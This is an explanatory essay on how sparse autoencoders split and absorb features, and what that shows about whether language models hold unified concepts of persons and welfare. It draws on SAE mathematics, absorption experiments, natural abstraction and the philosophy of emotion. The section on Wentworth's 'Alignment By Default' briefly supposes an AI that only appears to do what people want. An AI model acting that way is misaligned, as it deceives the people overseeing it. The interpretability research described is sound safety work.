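# Feature splitting and absorption as evidence about how language models represent people and welfare

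## How sparse autoencoders divide a model's activity into features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. The SAE rebuilds each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few items from a long list, which it learns during training. The list is called a dictionary, and each item is called a dictionary feature, or a "latent" in many papers. Researchers have found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, bugs in computer code, expressions of sadness and Margaret Thatcher. SAEs are appealing largely because nobody has to decide beforehand what to look for.

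Two effects make these lists harder to interpret. When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same model, several narrow features often replace one broad feature, which is called feature splitting. In feature absorption, the broad feature remains but doesn't fire on some of the cases it should cover, because a narrower feature fires instead. Both effects bear on whether a language model has a unified concept of a person, or of welfare (how well or badly things go for someone). A concept is unified to the extent that its representation has a common part that the model uses across all the cases the word covers. A dictionary with forty features for forty kinds of suffering, and none for suffering in general, might reflect a model that lacks such a common part, or it might only reflect how SAEs work.

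### Concepts as directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. The list is often several thousand numbers long. A list of *n* numbers is a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space of *n* dimensions. A single number, or neuron, usually doesn't stand for just one thing. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

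The alternative is to look at directions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents a concept as a direction in its activation space, and the more strongly the concept is present, the further the activations extend that way. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, which are vectors that stand for words: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies near "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write a linear representation of several concepts at once as a weighted sum,

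$$x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \dots$$

where $W_i$ is the direction of concept *i* and $x_i$ is the strength with which it is present. The review of later evidence in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) comes down heavily in favour of the hypothesis, with the qualification that concepts need not have unique directions at right angles to one another. A single line may also be too simple for some concepts. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, discuss models whose activations for days and months form a circle in a plane, although researchers still dispute whether the circle is a basic unit or a by-product of several ordinary directions.

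A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to each other, yet a model with a few thousand dimensions per layer seems to represent millions of concepts. The superposition hypothesis is that the model uses directions that are only nearly at right angles, and that their overlap causes little interference as long as few concepts are present at once. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, explains that if any two directions may overlap by up to ε, at least $e^{c\varepsilon^2 n}$ directions fit, for some constant *c*, so the number grows exponentially with *n*.

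Elhage and colleagues produced this effect in a tiny network trained to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, arranged in two pairs with opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Features arranged this way interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so when two neighbouring features are both present at strength 1, a reading of the first gives 1.31 instead of 1. The researchers said it was very unclear how far these toy results carry over to real networks.

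### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

If activations are sums of many overlapping directions, with only a few in play at any moment, then one might recover the directions from the activations alone. An SAE attempts this in two steps. The encoder takes an activation vector *x* and computes how strongly each dictionary feature fires:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{enc}_i \cdot x + b^{enc}_i\right)$$

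ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a feature either fires with some positive strength or does not fire. The decoder then adds up the directions of the features that fired, each multiplied by its strength:

$$\hat{x} = b^{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, W^{dec}_i$$

Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small on average:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, \|W^{dec}_i\|$$

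Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used this version on Claude 3 Sonnet, then the mid-sized commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. The team reposted the paper under the same title in 2026. The first term of the loss penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises each feature that fires, in proportion to its strength $f_i$ multiplied by the length of its direction. Without the length, training could lower the penalty by shrinking $f_i$ and stretching the direction to compensate.

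This loss has no term for meaning, so researchers name the features afterwards, usually by reading the passages on which each one fires. A dictionary feature has two parts, a rule in the encoder for when it fires and a direction in the decoder that it adds to the reconstruction. The direction may closely match a concept even though the rule misses some of the concept's cases.

The researcher chooses the width, *F*, which is the number of features in the dictionary, and the sparsity coefficient, λ, which sets how strongly training penalizes feature activity. As Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, a higher λ gives a sparser code but a worse reconstruction. Sparsity is usually measured by L0, the average number of features active on one input. Some newer designs drop the penalty and set this number directly. A TopK SAE,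 for example, keeps only the *k* strongest features on each input.

Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features fired on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features never fired on a sample of ten million tokens. SAEs for smaller models have fewer features. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, which presents Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 3 models, recommends a width of 262,000 and an L0 of 30 to 60 for most users.

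### Measuring what a feature tracks

Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point the same way:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for vectors at a right angle and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Researchers use it to match features across dictionaries and to check whether a feature's direction is close to one found by other means.

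Researchers also commonly find directions with a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations from labelled examples, such as sentences about grief and sentences about something else. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information in an easily readable form, but this does not show that the model uses it. Shi and colleagues point out that researchers can read a broad range of properties this way even from networks with random weights.

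The precision of a probe or feature is the share of its firings that are correct, and its recall is the share of true cases on which it fires. The F1 score combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$, which is low if either one is low. A feature can have high precision but low recall. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), one of the first papers on the method, includes a feature that fires only on apostrophes but misses some of them.

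This affects how much to trust a feature's name, because reading the passages on which a feature fires tests precision but not recall. The checks in *Scaling Monosemanticity* have the same limitation. The researchers had a language model grade roughly a thousand firings of each of four features against its label, and the strong firings matched very well. They had no comparable measure of recall, because it is hard to collect an unbiased sample of text about an abstract concept. As a basic check, they did confirm that the Golden Gate Bridge feature fires on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

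Steering and ablation test what a direction does. In steering, a researcher adds a direction to the activations, or holds a feature at a chosen strength, and watches how the model's behaviour changes. With the Golden Gate Bridge feature held at ten times its normal maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet described itself as the bridge. In ablation, the researcher removes a feature or direction to see what the model can no longer do. One test in *Scaling Monosemanticity* used the unfinished text 'John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels'. The two features that contributed most to the model predicting "sad" rather than "happy" were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness, crying and grief.

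### The first reports of splitting

Bricken and colleagues coined the term "feature splitting". They trained SAEs with different numbers of features on a one-layer language model. The SAE with 512 features had one feature for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols, and it seemed to fire on every token of base64 strings. The SAE with 4,096 features had three base64 features, and the one with 16,384 had many more. Of the three, one fired mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. The third fired on base64 strings that encode ordinary text, a pattern the researchers recognized only after noticing its strong response to the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. Together, the three seemed to cover everything the single feature had covered.

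Whether such a split reflects a real difference in the model depends on the case. The letter and digit features led to nearly the same predictions, except that the model predicted a non-digit after a digit, which the researchers attributed to how the tokenizer splits strings. A feature for the word "the" in mathematical prose is stronger evidence of a real difference. In the small dictionary, it raised the odds of generic words such as "denominator" and "theorem". In the dictionary of 16,384 features, a version for machine learning raised the odds of "dataset" and "classifier", and a version for abstract algebra raised the odds of "quotient" and "subgroup". The model does treat these contexts differently, so the finer features capture something about it. But the directions of similar features were also at small angles to one another, so the features in such a cluster could well still share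 a common component.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of "true features", many of them in tight clusters, and that a small dictionary summarises each cluster with one broad feature. On this view, a dictionary's width matters fairly little because it only sets the level of detail. In their own data, however, features at one width could both split and merge at the next, so the refinements did not form a tree.

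The pattern reappeared in a commercial model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* traces a San Francisco feature in the 1-million-feature dictionary to two features in the 4-million one and eleven in the 34-million one, all close to the original in direction and more specific in meaning. The larger dictionaries also had features with no counterpart in the smaller ones, including a group about earthquakes. A bigger dictionary therefore adds new features as well as splitting old ones, so an increase in the number of features on a subject doesn't by itself show how many splits occurred.

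Even a dictionary of 34 million features lacked features for some concepts the model could use. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended heavily on how often it appeared in the training text, and larger dictionaries had features for rarer concepts. A missing feature is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. Several broader features may represent it together, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would for New York City.

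### Absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a different kind of gap when they studied how well SAE features track the first letters of words. They worked mostly with Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. One of its SAEs had a feature that seemed to detect words beginning with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It fired on many S words but not on "short", where a narrower feature for that word's various forms fired instead.

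The model still represented the first letter of "short". When the researchers ablated the "short" feature, the model's preference for the correct letter fell sharply. They then used a probe to find the "starts with S" direction and removed that direction from the "short" feature before ablating it, and the effect disappeared. So the "short" feature was carrying the information about S for this one word. "Starts with S" is usually called the parent feature and "short" the child, because the child is active only when the parent's concept is present. This arrangement reduces the sparsity penalty because one feature fires instead of two.

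Splitting need not lose any cases. In another SAE for the same model, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words beginning with a capital L and another for those beginning with a lower-case l, and the two together still identify the L words. In absorption, the parent feature stays in the dictionary but misses some cases. Its label still fits the words it fires on, so examining those words won't reveal that "short" is missing. A probe can reveal the omission because its labels come from outside the dictionary. The researchers found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, hundreds in all, and no SAE matched the probes at identifying first letters.

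Anyone can check first letters against a word list, but no such list exists for grief or fraud, and people disagree about where those concepts end. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) also distinguishes splits that introduce a new conceptual distinction from splits that only make the code sparser, and the two can look alike to someone who reads only the feature labels. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. The answer mattered little for their base64 strings, but it matters much more for concepts of people and what happens to them. When the features for grief, fraud or a named person multiply as the dictionary grows, the division may come from the model or from the autoencoder.

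## The argument from split features to scattered concepts

Forty separate features for kinds of suffering might lead a safety researcher to worry that an AI built on the model could never care about suffering in general. Getting from the forty features to that worry takes four steps:

1. As dictionaries grow, broad features for people, emotions and kinds of harm break up into narrower ones or develop gaps.
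2. Dictionary features are the units in which the model itself represents things.
3. A model that has no single unit for a concept has no unified concept.
4. An AI without a unified concept of a person or of welfare could care only about fragments, such as physical injury or financial loss, and might be indifferent to cases outside them.

Each step needs its own kind of evidence. To check whether features break up, researchers train dictionaries of several widths on one model and compare the inputs on which the features fire. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines both effects in these terms. If θ is the set of inputs on which a broad feature fires, and θ₁ to θᵣ are the sets for the narrower features, splitting means that

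$$\theta \approx \theta_1 \cup \dots \cup \theta_r, \qquad \theta_j \cap \theta_l \approx \emptyset \ \text{ for } j \neq l$$

In feature splitting, the sets of inputs on which the narrow features fire add up to roughly the set on which the broad feature fires, and they barely overlap. For a parent feature and a child concept *C*, absorption means that $\mu(C \cap \theta^c) > 0$, where μ measures the size of a set of inputs and $\theta^c$ is the set on which the parent doesn't fire. Both definitions are only about when features fire, so neither determines whether the narrow features' directions have a part in common.

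Some features stay broad even in a large dictionary. Templeton and colleagues found features in Claude 3 Sonnet that fire on a concept in several languages, and on both concrete instances and abstract discussions of it. These features also fire on images of the concept, although the researchers trained the SAEs only on text.

If dictionary features are the model's own units, other methods and other models should give the same ones. The evidence for this is mixed. Bricken and colleagues trained two one-layer models from different random starting weights and matched each feature from one with the most similar feature from the other. The median correlation between their firing patterns was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons, so the features are at least partly reproducible. But when Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of a first one, it decomposed a feature for Einstein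 into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", so that feature is hardly a basic unit.

Whether a model that lacks a single unit for a concept also lacks a unified concept depends partly on what "unified" means. Once that is defined, probes, steering and ablation can test whether the model has one. The claim about an AI's concern for people needs evidence from training. Researchers could train a model to protect people in some kinds of situation, then test whether it also protects them in others.

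### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues for nearly the opposite conclusion in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. His hypothesis is that very different learners will arrive at roughly the same concepts, because the world favours them. He starts from the idea that most details of a system make no difference far away from it. If balls bounce in a box, chaos soon wipes out all information about where each one started, and only the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box remain useful for prediction. A learner that has to predict distant things therefore benefits from keeping such summaries and dropping the rest.

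Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims. The first is that, for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything that matters at a distance. The second is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought. The third is that a wide variety of learners find and use approximately the same summaries. He described the hypothesis as mainly empirical and wrote that the tools to test it did not yet exist.

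In *Alignment By Default* he applies the idea to people. "Tree" is a natural abstraction because it summarises what one tree implies about distant trees and leaves out the positions of its molecules. He argues that "human" is natural in the same way. Human values are a less direct case because they are a property of humans, as branching patterns are a property of trees. He gives about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would contain a simple embedding of human values, meaning that some simple part of the system, such as a direction in its activations, would correspond to them. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* makes a narrower claim, that the natural concepts include the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other humans.

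*Alignment By Default* also describes the opposite possibility, that a model's concern could attach to the whole concept rather than to fragments of it. If a model already has a simple embedding of human values, later training on imperfect data about what people want could draw on that embedding, because using it is an easy way to score well. Wentworth thought this plausible but unlikely, giving the whole path about a 10% chance. The failure he most expected was a system that only looked as if it was doing what people wanted.

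Splitting alone is weak evidence against Wentworth's hypothesis, because his simple embedding may be a direction with no dictionary feature of its own. But the hypothesis has other problems. *Natural Abstractions*, a review by other researchers that also works through some of the mathematics, criticises the agenda's progress, methods and relevance to alignment. A concept that is good for prediction may also leave out some of what matters morally. Hidden pain, for example, may have few effects at a distance, but it matters a great deal to the person's welfare. Human writing contains many descriptions of hidden pain, though, so it isn't obvious how large this gap would be in models trained on it.

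### Five senses of unity

People who disagree about whether a model has "one concept" of suffering may mean different things by the phrase. The table lists five of these meanings. A subspace, in the second row, is the set of all directions one can make by combining a few given directions, such as the plane formed by two.

| Sense of unity | What it requires | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | A single dictionary feature fires on all the cases | Measure the feature's recall on labelled cases |
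| One direction or small subspace | The cases differ from other inputs along the same direction, or the same few | Fit a probe to all the cases at once |
| Shared geometry | The cases lie close together or form an orderly pattern | Compare cosines and distances inside and outside the concept |
| Common causal role | The same component affects the model's behaviour in similar ways across the cases | Steer with the component, or ablate it, in each kind of case |
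| Transfer to new cases | What works for some kinds of case works for others | Train a probe on some kinds and test it on kinds left out |

A concept can be unified in one sense and divided in another. In the first-letter experiments by Chanin and colleagues, "starts with S" had a common direction, but no single feature fired on every case. Days of the week may lie on a circle around zero, in which case they share a plane but not a direction, because points on opposite sides of the circle have opposite directions.

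A representation can also transfer between contexts without having a causal role. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found directions for emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that carried over between contexts and influenced the model's outputs. Part of their evidence came from stories whose writer was not allowed to name the emotion. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) applied the same protocol to static word vectors, which give each word one fixed vector whatever its context. Averages of these vectors were enough to identify the emotions, even on new topics and without the emotion's name. One of the original stories, written for "desperate", is about a man facing arrest who has lost his job and whose wife has left him. It never uses the word but contains many words that often appear near it.

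So a probe can pass a transfer test just because the cases share vocabulary. The word-vector study does not address the steering evidence, which is about what the directions do inside Claude. A good transfer test for suffering would therefore use cases that share few words, and follow the probe with steering or ablation.

A component's causal role and its transfer to new kinds of case matter most in assessing an AI's concern for people. If one component affects how the model treats a bereaved parent, a cheated customer and a bullied child, and also does so in kinds of case the researchers left out, it makes little difference whether an SAE represents it with one feature or forty. A single feature that fires in all three cases but has no effect on behaviour would be much less reassuring.

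### Unity comes in degrees

A simple model shows why "unified or scattered?" has no yes-or-no answer. Suppose a concept covers several cases, such as kinds of suffering, and the language model represents case *k* with the vector

$$v_k = s + e_k$$

Here *s* is the part that all the cases share, and $e_k$ is private to case *k*. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the private parts have equal length and lie at right angles to *s* and to each other. The products between different parts are then zero, which leaves $v_j \cdot v_k = |s|^2$ for two different cases. Each vector has squared length $|s|^2 + |e|^2$, so the cosine similarity between any two cases is

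$$\cos(v_j, v_k) = \frac{|s|^2}{|s|^2 + |e|^2}$$

If the squared lengths are 20 for the shared part and 1 for the private part, the cosine is 0.95, and the vectors for the cases are nearly the same. If both squared lengths are 1, the cosine is 0.5. If there is no shared part, it is 0. The cosine falls smoothly as the shared part shrinks, so there is no natural point at which one concept becomes several.

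Even at a cosine of 0.5, the common part is easy to find and use. Every case has a dot product of $|s|^2$ with *s*, so a detector pointed along *s* responds equally to all of them. A researcher who doesn't know *s* can estimate it by averaging the cases. With *K* cases, the private parts in the average shrink to a squared length of $|e|^2/K$. For forty kinds of suffering with shared and private parts of equal length, the average has a cosine of 0.99 with *s*.

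Even a small shared part can matter if the feature fires strongly. In the first-letter experiments, the "short" feature's direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe for words beginning with S, about a fifth of the main S feature's cosine. But on the word "short" it fired about five times as strongly as the main feature, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Chanin and colleagues describe such a feature's direction as the sum of "short" and "starts with S", which has the form $e_k + s$.

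In the simple model, the cosine between two cases is the square of each one's cosine with *s*. If the probe pointed exactly along *s*, two word features like "short" would have a cosine of about 0.014 with each other. Random directions in a space of 2,500 dimensions typically have cosines of around 0.02, positive or negative. Comparing the narrow features only with one another would therefore not reveal what they have in common, even though the model uses it. A better method is to find a candidate for the common direction first, with a probe or an average, and compare each feature with that.

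Real representations may overlap only partly. Grief and loneliness, for example, may share a part that grief and toothache don't. The shared part may also have nothing to do with suffering. If all the examples of suffering are short English stories about one character, their vectors may overlap because of the genre. Researchers therefore need a control, such as similar stories in which the character has a pleasant afternoon. If those overlap with the suffering stories as much as the suffering stories overlap with each other, the shared part isn't about suffering.

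The model also shows why the number of features is weak evidence about *s*. A dictionary can give each $v_k$ its own feature and rebuild every case with one active feature instead of two, whether *s* is long, short or absent.

### How far splitting should move one's beliefs

Bayes' rule gives a way to put a number on this. The odds that a concept is scattered, after some evidence *E*, are the earlier odds multiplied by how much more probable the evidence is if the concept is scattered:

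$$\frac{P(\text{scattered} \mid E)}{P(\text{unified} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{scattered})}{P(\text{unified})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{scattered})}{P(E \mid \text{unified})}$$

The probabilities below are invented for illustration, and they treat "unified" and "scattered" as two clear alternatives.

Suppose a wide dictionary splits a unified concept with probability 0.95 and a scattered one with probability 0.99. Someone who starts at even odds and then sees a split should raise the probability that the concept is scattered only to 0.99/(0.99 + 0.95), or 51%, because a split was almost certain either way. The absence of a split would be far more informative. It has probability 0.05 if the concept is unified and 0.01 if it is scattered, so it would lower the probability of a scattered concept to 17%.

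Suppose a researcher then runs a transfer test that a unified concept fails with probability 0.2 and a scattered one fails with probability 0.7. A failure raises the probability that the concept is scattered from 51% to 78%, and a pass lowers it to 28%.

| Evidence, starting from even odds | Chance that the concept is scattered |
|---|---|
| The feature splits | 51% |
| The feature splits and the transfer test fails | 78% |
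| The feature splits and the transfer test succeeds | 28% |

Finding more splits adds little evidence. Ten independent splits, each with the same probabilities, would raise the chance only to 60%, and splits in one dictionary are not independent, because the same training produced them all.

The result depends heavily on the 0.95 probability that an SAE splits a unified concept. If that probability were 0.5, a single split would raise the chance that a concept is scattered to 66%. The argument therefore depends on how often SAEs split concepts that researchers already know to be unified. The transfer numbers also affect the result. If shared vocabulary let a scattered concept pass the transfer test 60% of the time instead of 30%, a pass would lower the chance that the concept is scattered only to 44%.

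### Whether people have single concepts

All this assumes that the model's concept has one thing to match. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether there is one thing to match even in people. The philosopher Paul Griffiths, in *Is Emotion a Natural Kind?*, compares "emotion" with "jade", a word that covers two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Someone shoved in a nightclub queue may spin round in anger before thinking, while guilt over a failing marriage can shape someone's plans for a long time. Griffiths argues that the mechanisms behind such states differ too much for one theory to explain them all.

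He separates this from the question of whether the concept has a single definition. "Vitamin" is easy to define, but vitamins are varied chemicals that do different jobs in the body. He tests for a natural kind by asking whether findings about a sample extend reliably to the rest of the category. This closely resembles the transfer test for a model. It allows for degrees, since some categories support much better predictions than others.

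The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, in *Are Emotions Natural Kinds?* (2006), extends the doubt to particular emotions such as anger, sadness and fear. She says each could be a natural kind if its instances shared either a cluster of observable properties or a common cause. A driver who shakes a fist and a person who sits seething in a boardroom look different, but both would be cases of anger if the same mechanism produced them. Barrett reviews evidence that she considers inconsistent with either possibility. Andrea Scarantino, in *How to define emotions scientifically*, agrees that the everyday categories are not natural kinds, but thinks that heavily revised ones could be. If Griffiths or Barrett is right, a model's separate representations of anger might be an accurate description of people.

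Well-being raises a similar dispute. Alexandrova argues in *Is there a single concept of well-being?* that the word's meaning depends partly on who is asking and why, so a development economist, a doctor and a close friend apply different standards. Gavran Miloš (2026), in *Capabilitarian Well-Being and the Limits of Contextualism*, retells Alexandrova's example of Masha, a pregnant woman who falls in the street. A stranger checks whether she can walk. Over dinner, a friend hears about Masha's regret at leaving her PhD and her partner's insecure job, and concludes that she is not doing well. A social worker considers her savings and her family's support and concludes that she is doing well.

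Gavran Miloš accepts that the standards vary but, like the philosophers Guy Fletcher and Jennifer Hawkins, denies that well-being is therefore several things. Fletcher's example is someone who is "doing well" a few days after a serious car crash. The standard is lower than usual, but the concept may be the same. Alexandrova herself allows that all talk of well-being may have a common core. In the simple model, the dispute is partly about how large *s* is.

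The three people who assess Masha can each look after her competently without agreeing on a definition of welfare, and probably without having one. So caring well doesn't seem to require a single, complete concept of welfare, but it does require some way of relating different kinds of harm to each other. The friend asks about Masha's worries because he assumes she is physically fine. If she fainted at the table, he would stop asking about the PhD and call a doctor. He can also weigh one kind of harm against another, for instance if the doctor recommended a treatment that would frighten her. Someone with a separate routine for each kind of harm might do just as well on familiar cases, but would have no guidance when two routines conflicted or a new kind of harm came up.

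## How training alone can split or absorb a concept

The more often SAEs split concepts that the model represents as one, the less a split reveals about the model. Researchers can study this with concepts they know are unified, either because they built the concept into artificial data or because they can check it against a word list. Two mechanisms can divide such a concept. Absorption affects broad concepts that include narrower ones, as distress includes grief and fear. Tiling affects concepts that vary continuously, when an SAE covers the range with many features that each respond to a small part of it.

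### The arithmetic of absorption

Suppose a model represents distress with a direction *p*, and adds a further direction $c_k$ when the distress is one of four kinds (grief, fear, loneliness or shame). The five directions have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Distress is present in 25% of inputs. Each kind is present in 5%, and no two occur together, so another 5% of inputs contain distress of no particular kind. The concept of distress is as unified as it can be here, because the model adds the same *p* at the same strength whenever distress is present.

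An SAE with five features could copy this arrangement exactly, with one feature for distress and one for each kind. On a passage about grief, two features would then fire at strength 1. The L1 penalty is the sum of the feature strengths, before training multiplies it by λ. For this faithful code it averages

$$0.05 \times 1 + 0.20 \times 2 = 0.45$$

A cheaper code exists with the same number of features. Let the grief feature have the direction $(p + c_{grief})/\sqrt{2}$, where dividing by √2 keeps the length at 1, and treat the other three kinds in the same way. One feature firing at strength √2 then rebuilds the whole of $p + c_{grief}$, and the distress feature doesn't need to fire. The average penalty becomes

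$$0.05 \times 1 + 0.20 \times \sqrt{2} = 0.33$$

| | Faithful code | Absorbed code |
|---|---|---|
| Average L1 penalty | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Average number of active features | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Recall of the "distress" feature | 100% | 20% |

The model is the same in both columns. In the absorbed code, the feature that looks like "distress" fires only on distress that is none of the four specific kinds, which is a fifth of the true cases. Simple encoder weights can produce this. If the feature's encoder direction is $p - c_1 - c_2 - c_3 - c_4$, its dot product with the activations is 1 for distress alone and 0 for distress of any of the four kinds. Its decoder direction is still *p*, so the direction that determines when the feature fires no longer matches the direction it adds.

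No code that rebuilds these inputs exactly can have a lower penalty than the absorbed code. Steps with a total length of *L* can't reach a point further away than *L*, so the strengths of unit-length features must add up to at least the length of the activation vector. That length is 1 for *p* and √2 for $p + c_k$, and the absorbed code's penalty equals it in both cases. Suppose distress is present on a share *P* of inputs, and a share *q* of those cases belong to kinds with their own features. Absorption then lowers the average penalty by $(2 - \sqrt{2})Pq$, and the recall of the distress feature falls to $1 - q$. If every case belongs to such a kind, the broad feature never fires and the split is complete.

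Different tests would give different impressions of this dictionary. Ablating the distress feature would remove *p* from only a fifth of the cases, but steering with it would still work, because its decoder direction is correct. The four narrow features also still contain the common part, so the average of their directions has a cosine of 0.89 with *p*.

Training proceeds by small adjustments, so it matters whether the loss falls all the way from the faithful code to the absorbed one. Chanin and colleagues prove that it does for one broad feature and one narrow one. They measure absorption with a number δ, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (full). As δ grows, the narrow feature's direction gains δ times the broad one, and the broad feature fires at only 1 − δ when both concepts are present. The reconstruction stays perfect, while the summed strength on those inputs is 2 − δ, which falls steadily.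 This calculation doesn't penalize the narrow feature's direction for growing longer. If the loss does penalize length, as in the one Templeton and colleagues used, the sum becomes $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$, which also falls steadily, from 2 to 1.41.

Shi and colleagues point out that the proof compares only the codes on this one path, and assumes perpendicular directions and concepts of constant strength. It therefore doesn't show that the best possible dictionary absorbs. The argument from length does show this for the distress example, but a real model's activations fit such assumptions much less neatly. They also note that the proof doesn't involve superposition, so absorption can occur even when every concept has its own direction, perpendicular to all the others.

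### Absorption in artificial data

Chanin and colleagues first tested the idea on data with four known concepts, each represented by a direction perpendicular to the others in a 50-dimensional space. One concept was present in 25% of inputs and the other three in 5% each. They trained an SAE with exactly four features on 100 million examples. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly.

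They then made one of the 5% concepts occur only when the 25% concept was present, and changed nothing else. The broad feature stopped firing on inputs that contained both concepts, and the narrow feature's direction became a mixture of the two concepts' directions. The SAE still recovered the two unrelated concepts perfectly. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a post about the same experiments, reports that on an input with both concepts, the narrow feature had a strength of 1.42 and the broad one had a strength of 0. The arithmetic above predicts √2, or about 1.41, for the narrow feature.

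Real concepts vary in strength, but the two components of an absorbing feature can't vary separately. When the researchers let the broad concept's strength vary slightly, absorption became partial. In one set of examples, the broad feature fired at 1.00 when its concept was present alone and at 0.22 when both concepts were present at full strength. It didn't fire at all when the narrow concept was present and the broad concept's strength dropped to 0.75. A researcher who treats weak firings as noise would also count the 0.22 as a miss.

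Absorption also occurred without a strict hierarchy. In another version, the narrow concept occurred without the broad one 5% of the time. With a mild sparsity penalty, the broad feature still fired at 0.61 when both concepts were present. With a penalty four times as large, it no longer fired on those inputs. Setting the number of active features directly doesn't prevent absorption. It also occurred in a variant of the TopK design, because using one feature where two would have fired frees the other for something else.

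Forcing the encoder and decoder to share weights removed absorption in these small experiments. In the distress example, absorption requires the broad feature's encoder to subtract the narrow directions while its decoder does not, which shared weights prevent. But when the researchers represented ten concepts in nine dimensions, the shared-weight SAE no longer rebuilt its inputs perfectly. They also had not yet tried the method on a language model. A commenter on the post said that shared weights make codes for real models much less sparse.

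*Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* also argues that the conditions for absorption are nearly everywhere, because any true statement of the form "X is Y" describes two concepts that occur together. For example, grief is distress, fraud is harm and a nurse is a person. The broad concepts involved in an AI's concern for people, such as distress, harm and person, all include narrower concepts in this way.

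### First letters in language models

Spelling suits an experiment on absorption because researchers can settle every label by looking at the word. The model can also state its answer in a single token, which lets them separate a gap in the dictionary from a gap in the model's knowledge. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B prompts with a few solved examples, such as "tartan" with T and "mirth" with M, followed by a new word. They trained probes and applied SAEs at the position of that word. To measure how strongly the model favoured the right letter *y*, they used its logits, the scores *g* that the model computes before turning them into probabilities:

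$$m = g[y] - \frac{1}{25} \sum_{l \neq y} g[l]$$

For the "short" example described earlier, ablating the narrow feature lowered this measure by more than 6, while ablating any other feature changed it by well under 0.5.

To find out how common such cases are, they computed an absorption rate for each letter in four steps.

1. They found the letter's main features by training a probe on the single most useful feature, then on the best two, and so on. An added feature counted if it raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. This step keeps an ordinary split, such as one feature for capital L and one for lower-case l, from counting as absorption.
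2. They collected the words that an ordinary probe classified correctly but on which none of the main features fired, and took a random 200 if there were more.
3. For each of these words, they estimated how much ablating each active feature would lower *m*.
4. They counted a word as absorbed if the feature with the largest effect had a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and led the next feature by at least 1.0.

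The rate is then

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{number of absorbed words}}{\text{number of words the probe classifies correctly}}$$

The researchers chose the three thresholds by looking at examples. They thought the results would be similar for any F1 threshold between 0.01 and 0.05, or any lead between 0.5 and 3.

Absorption was more common in SAEs with 65,000 features than in those with 16,000, and more common in sparser SAEs. Shi and colleagues report that the highest average rates were about 35%. The rate also varied widely from letter to letter. In the distress example, absorption affects 80% of cases. One likely reason the rate is higher there is that every common kind of distress has its own feature, while even an SAE with 65,000 features has none for most words.

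The main first-letter features tended to have high precision and low recall in very sparse SAEs, and low precision and high recall in SAEs with many active features. On average, F1 scores were highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. But the best setting differed between letters, and rare letters such as Z did best in the sparsest SAEs, so a researcher can't choose one sparsity that suits every concept.

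Chanin and colleagues also tried to change the model's answer by turning off the correct letter's feature and turning on another letter's. With the best SAEs, this had a substantial effect on average, but for individual words it often either succeeded completely or did nothing. The experiment didn't test why, but absorption could explain some of the failures, because turning off the main S feature has no effect on a word where it never fired.

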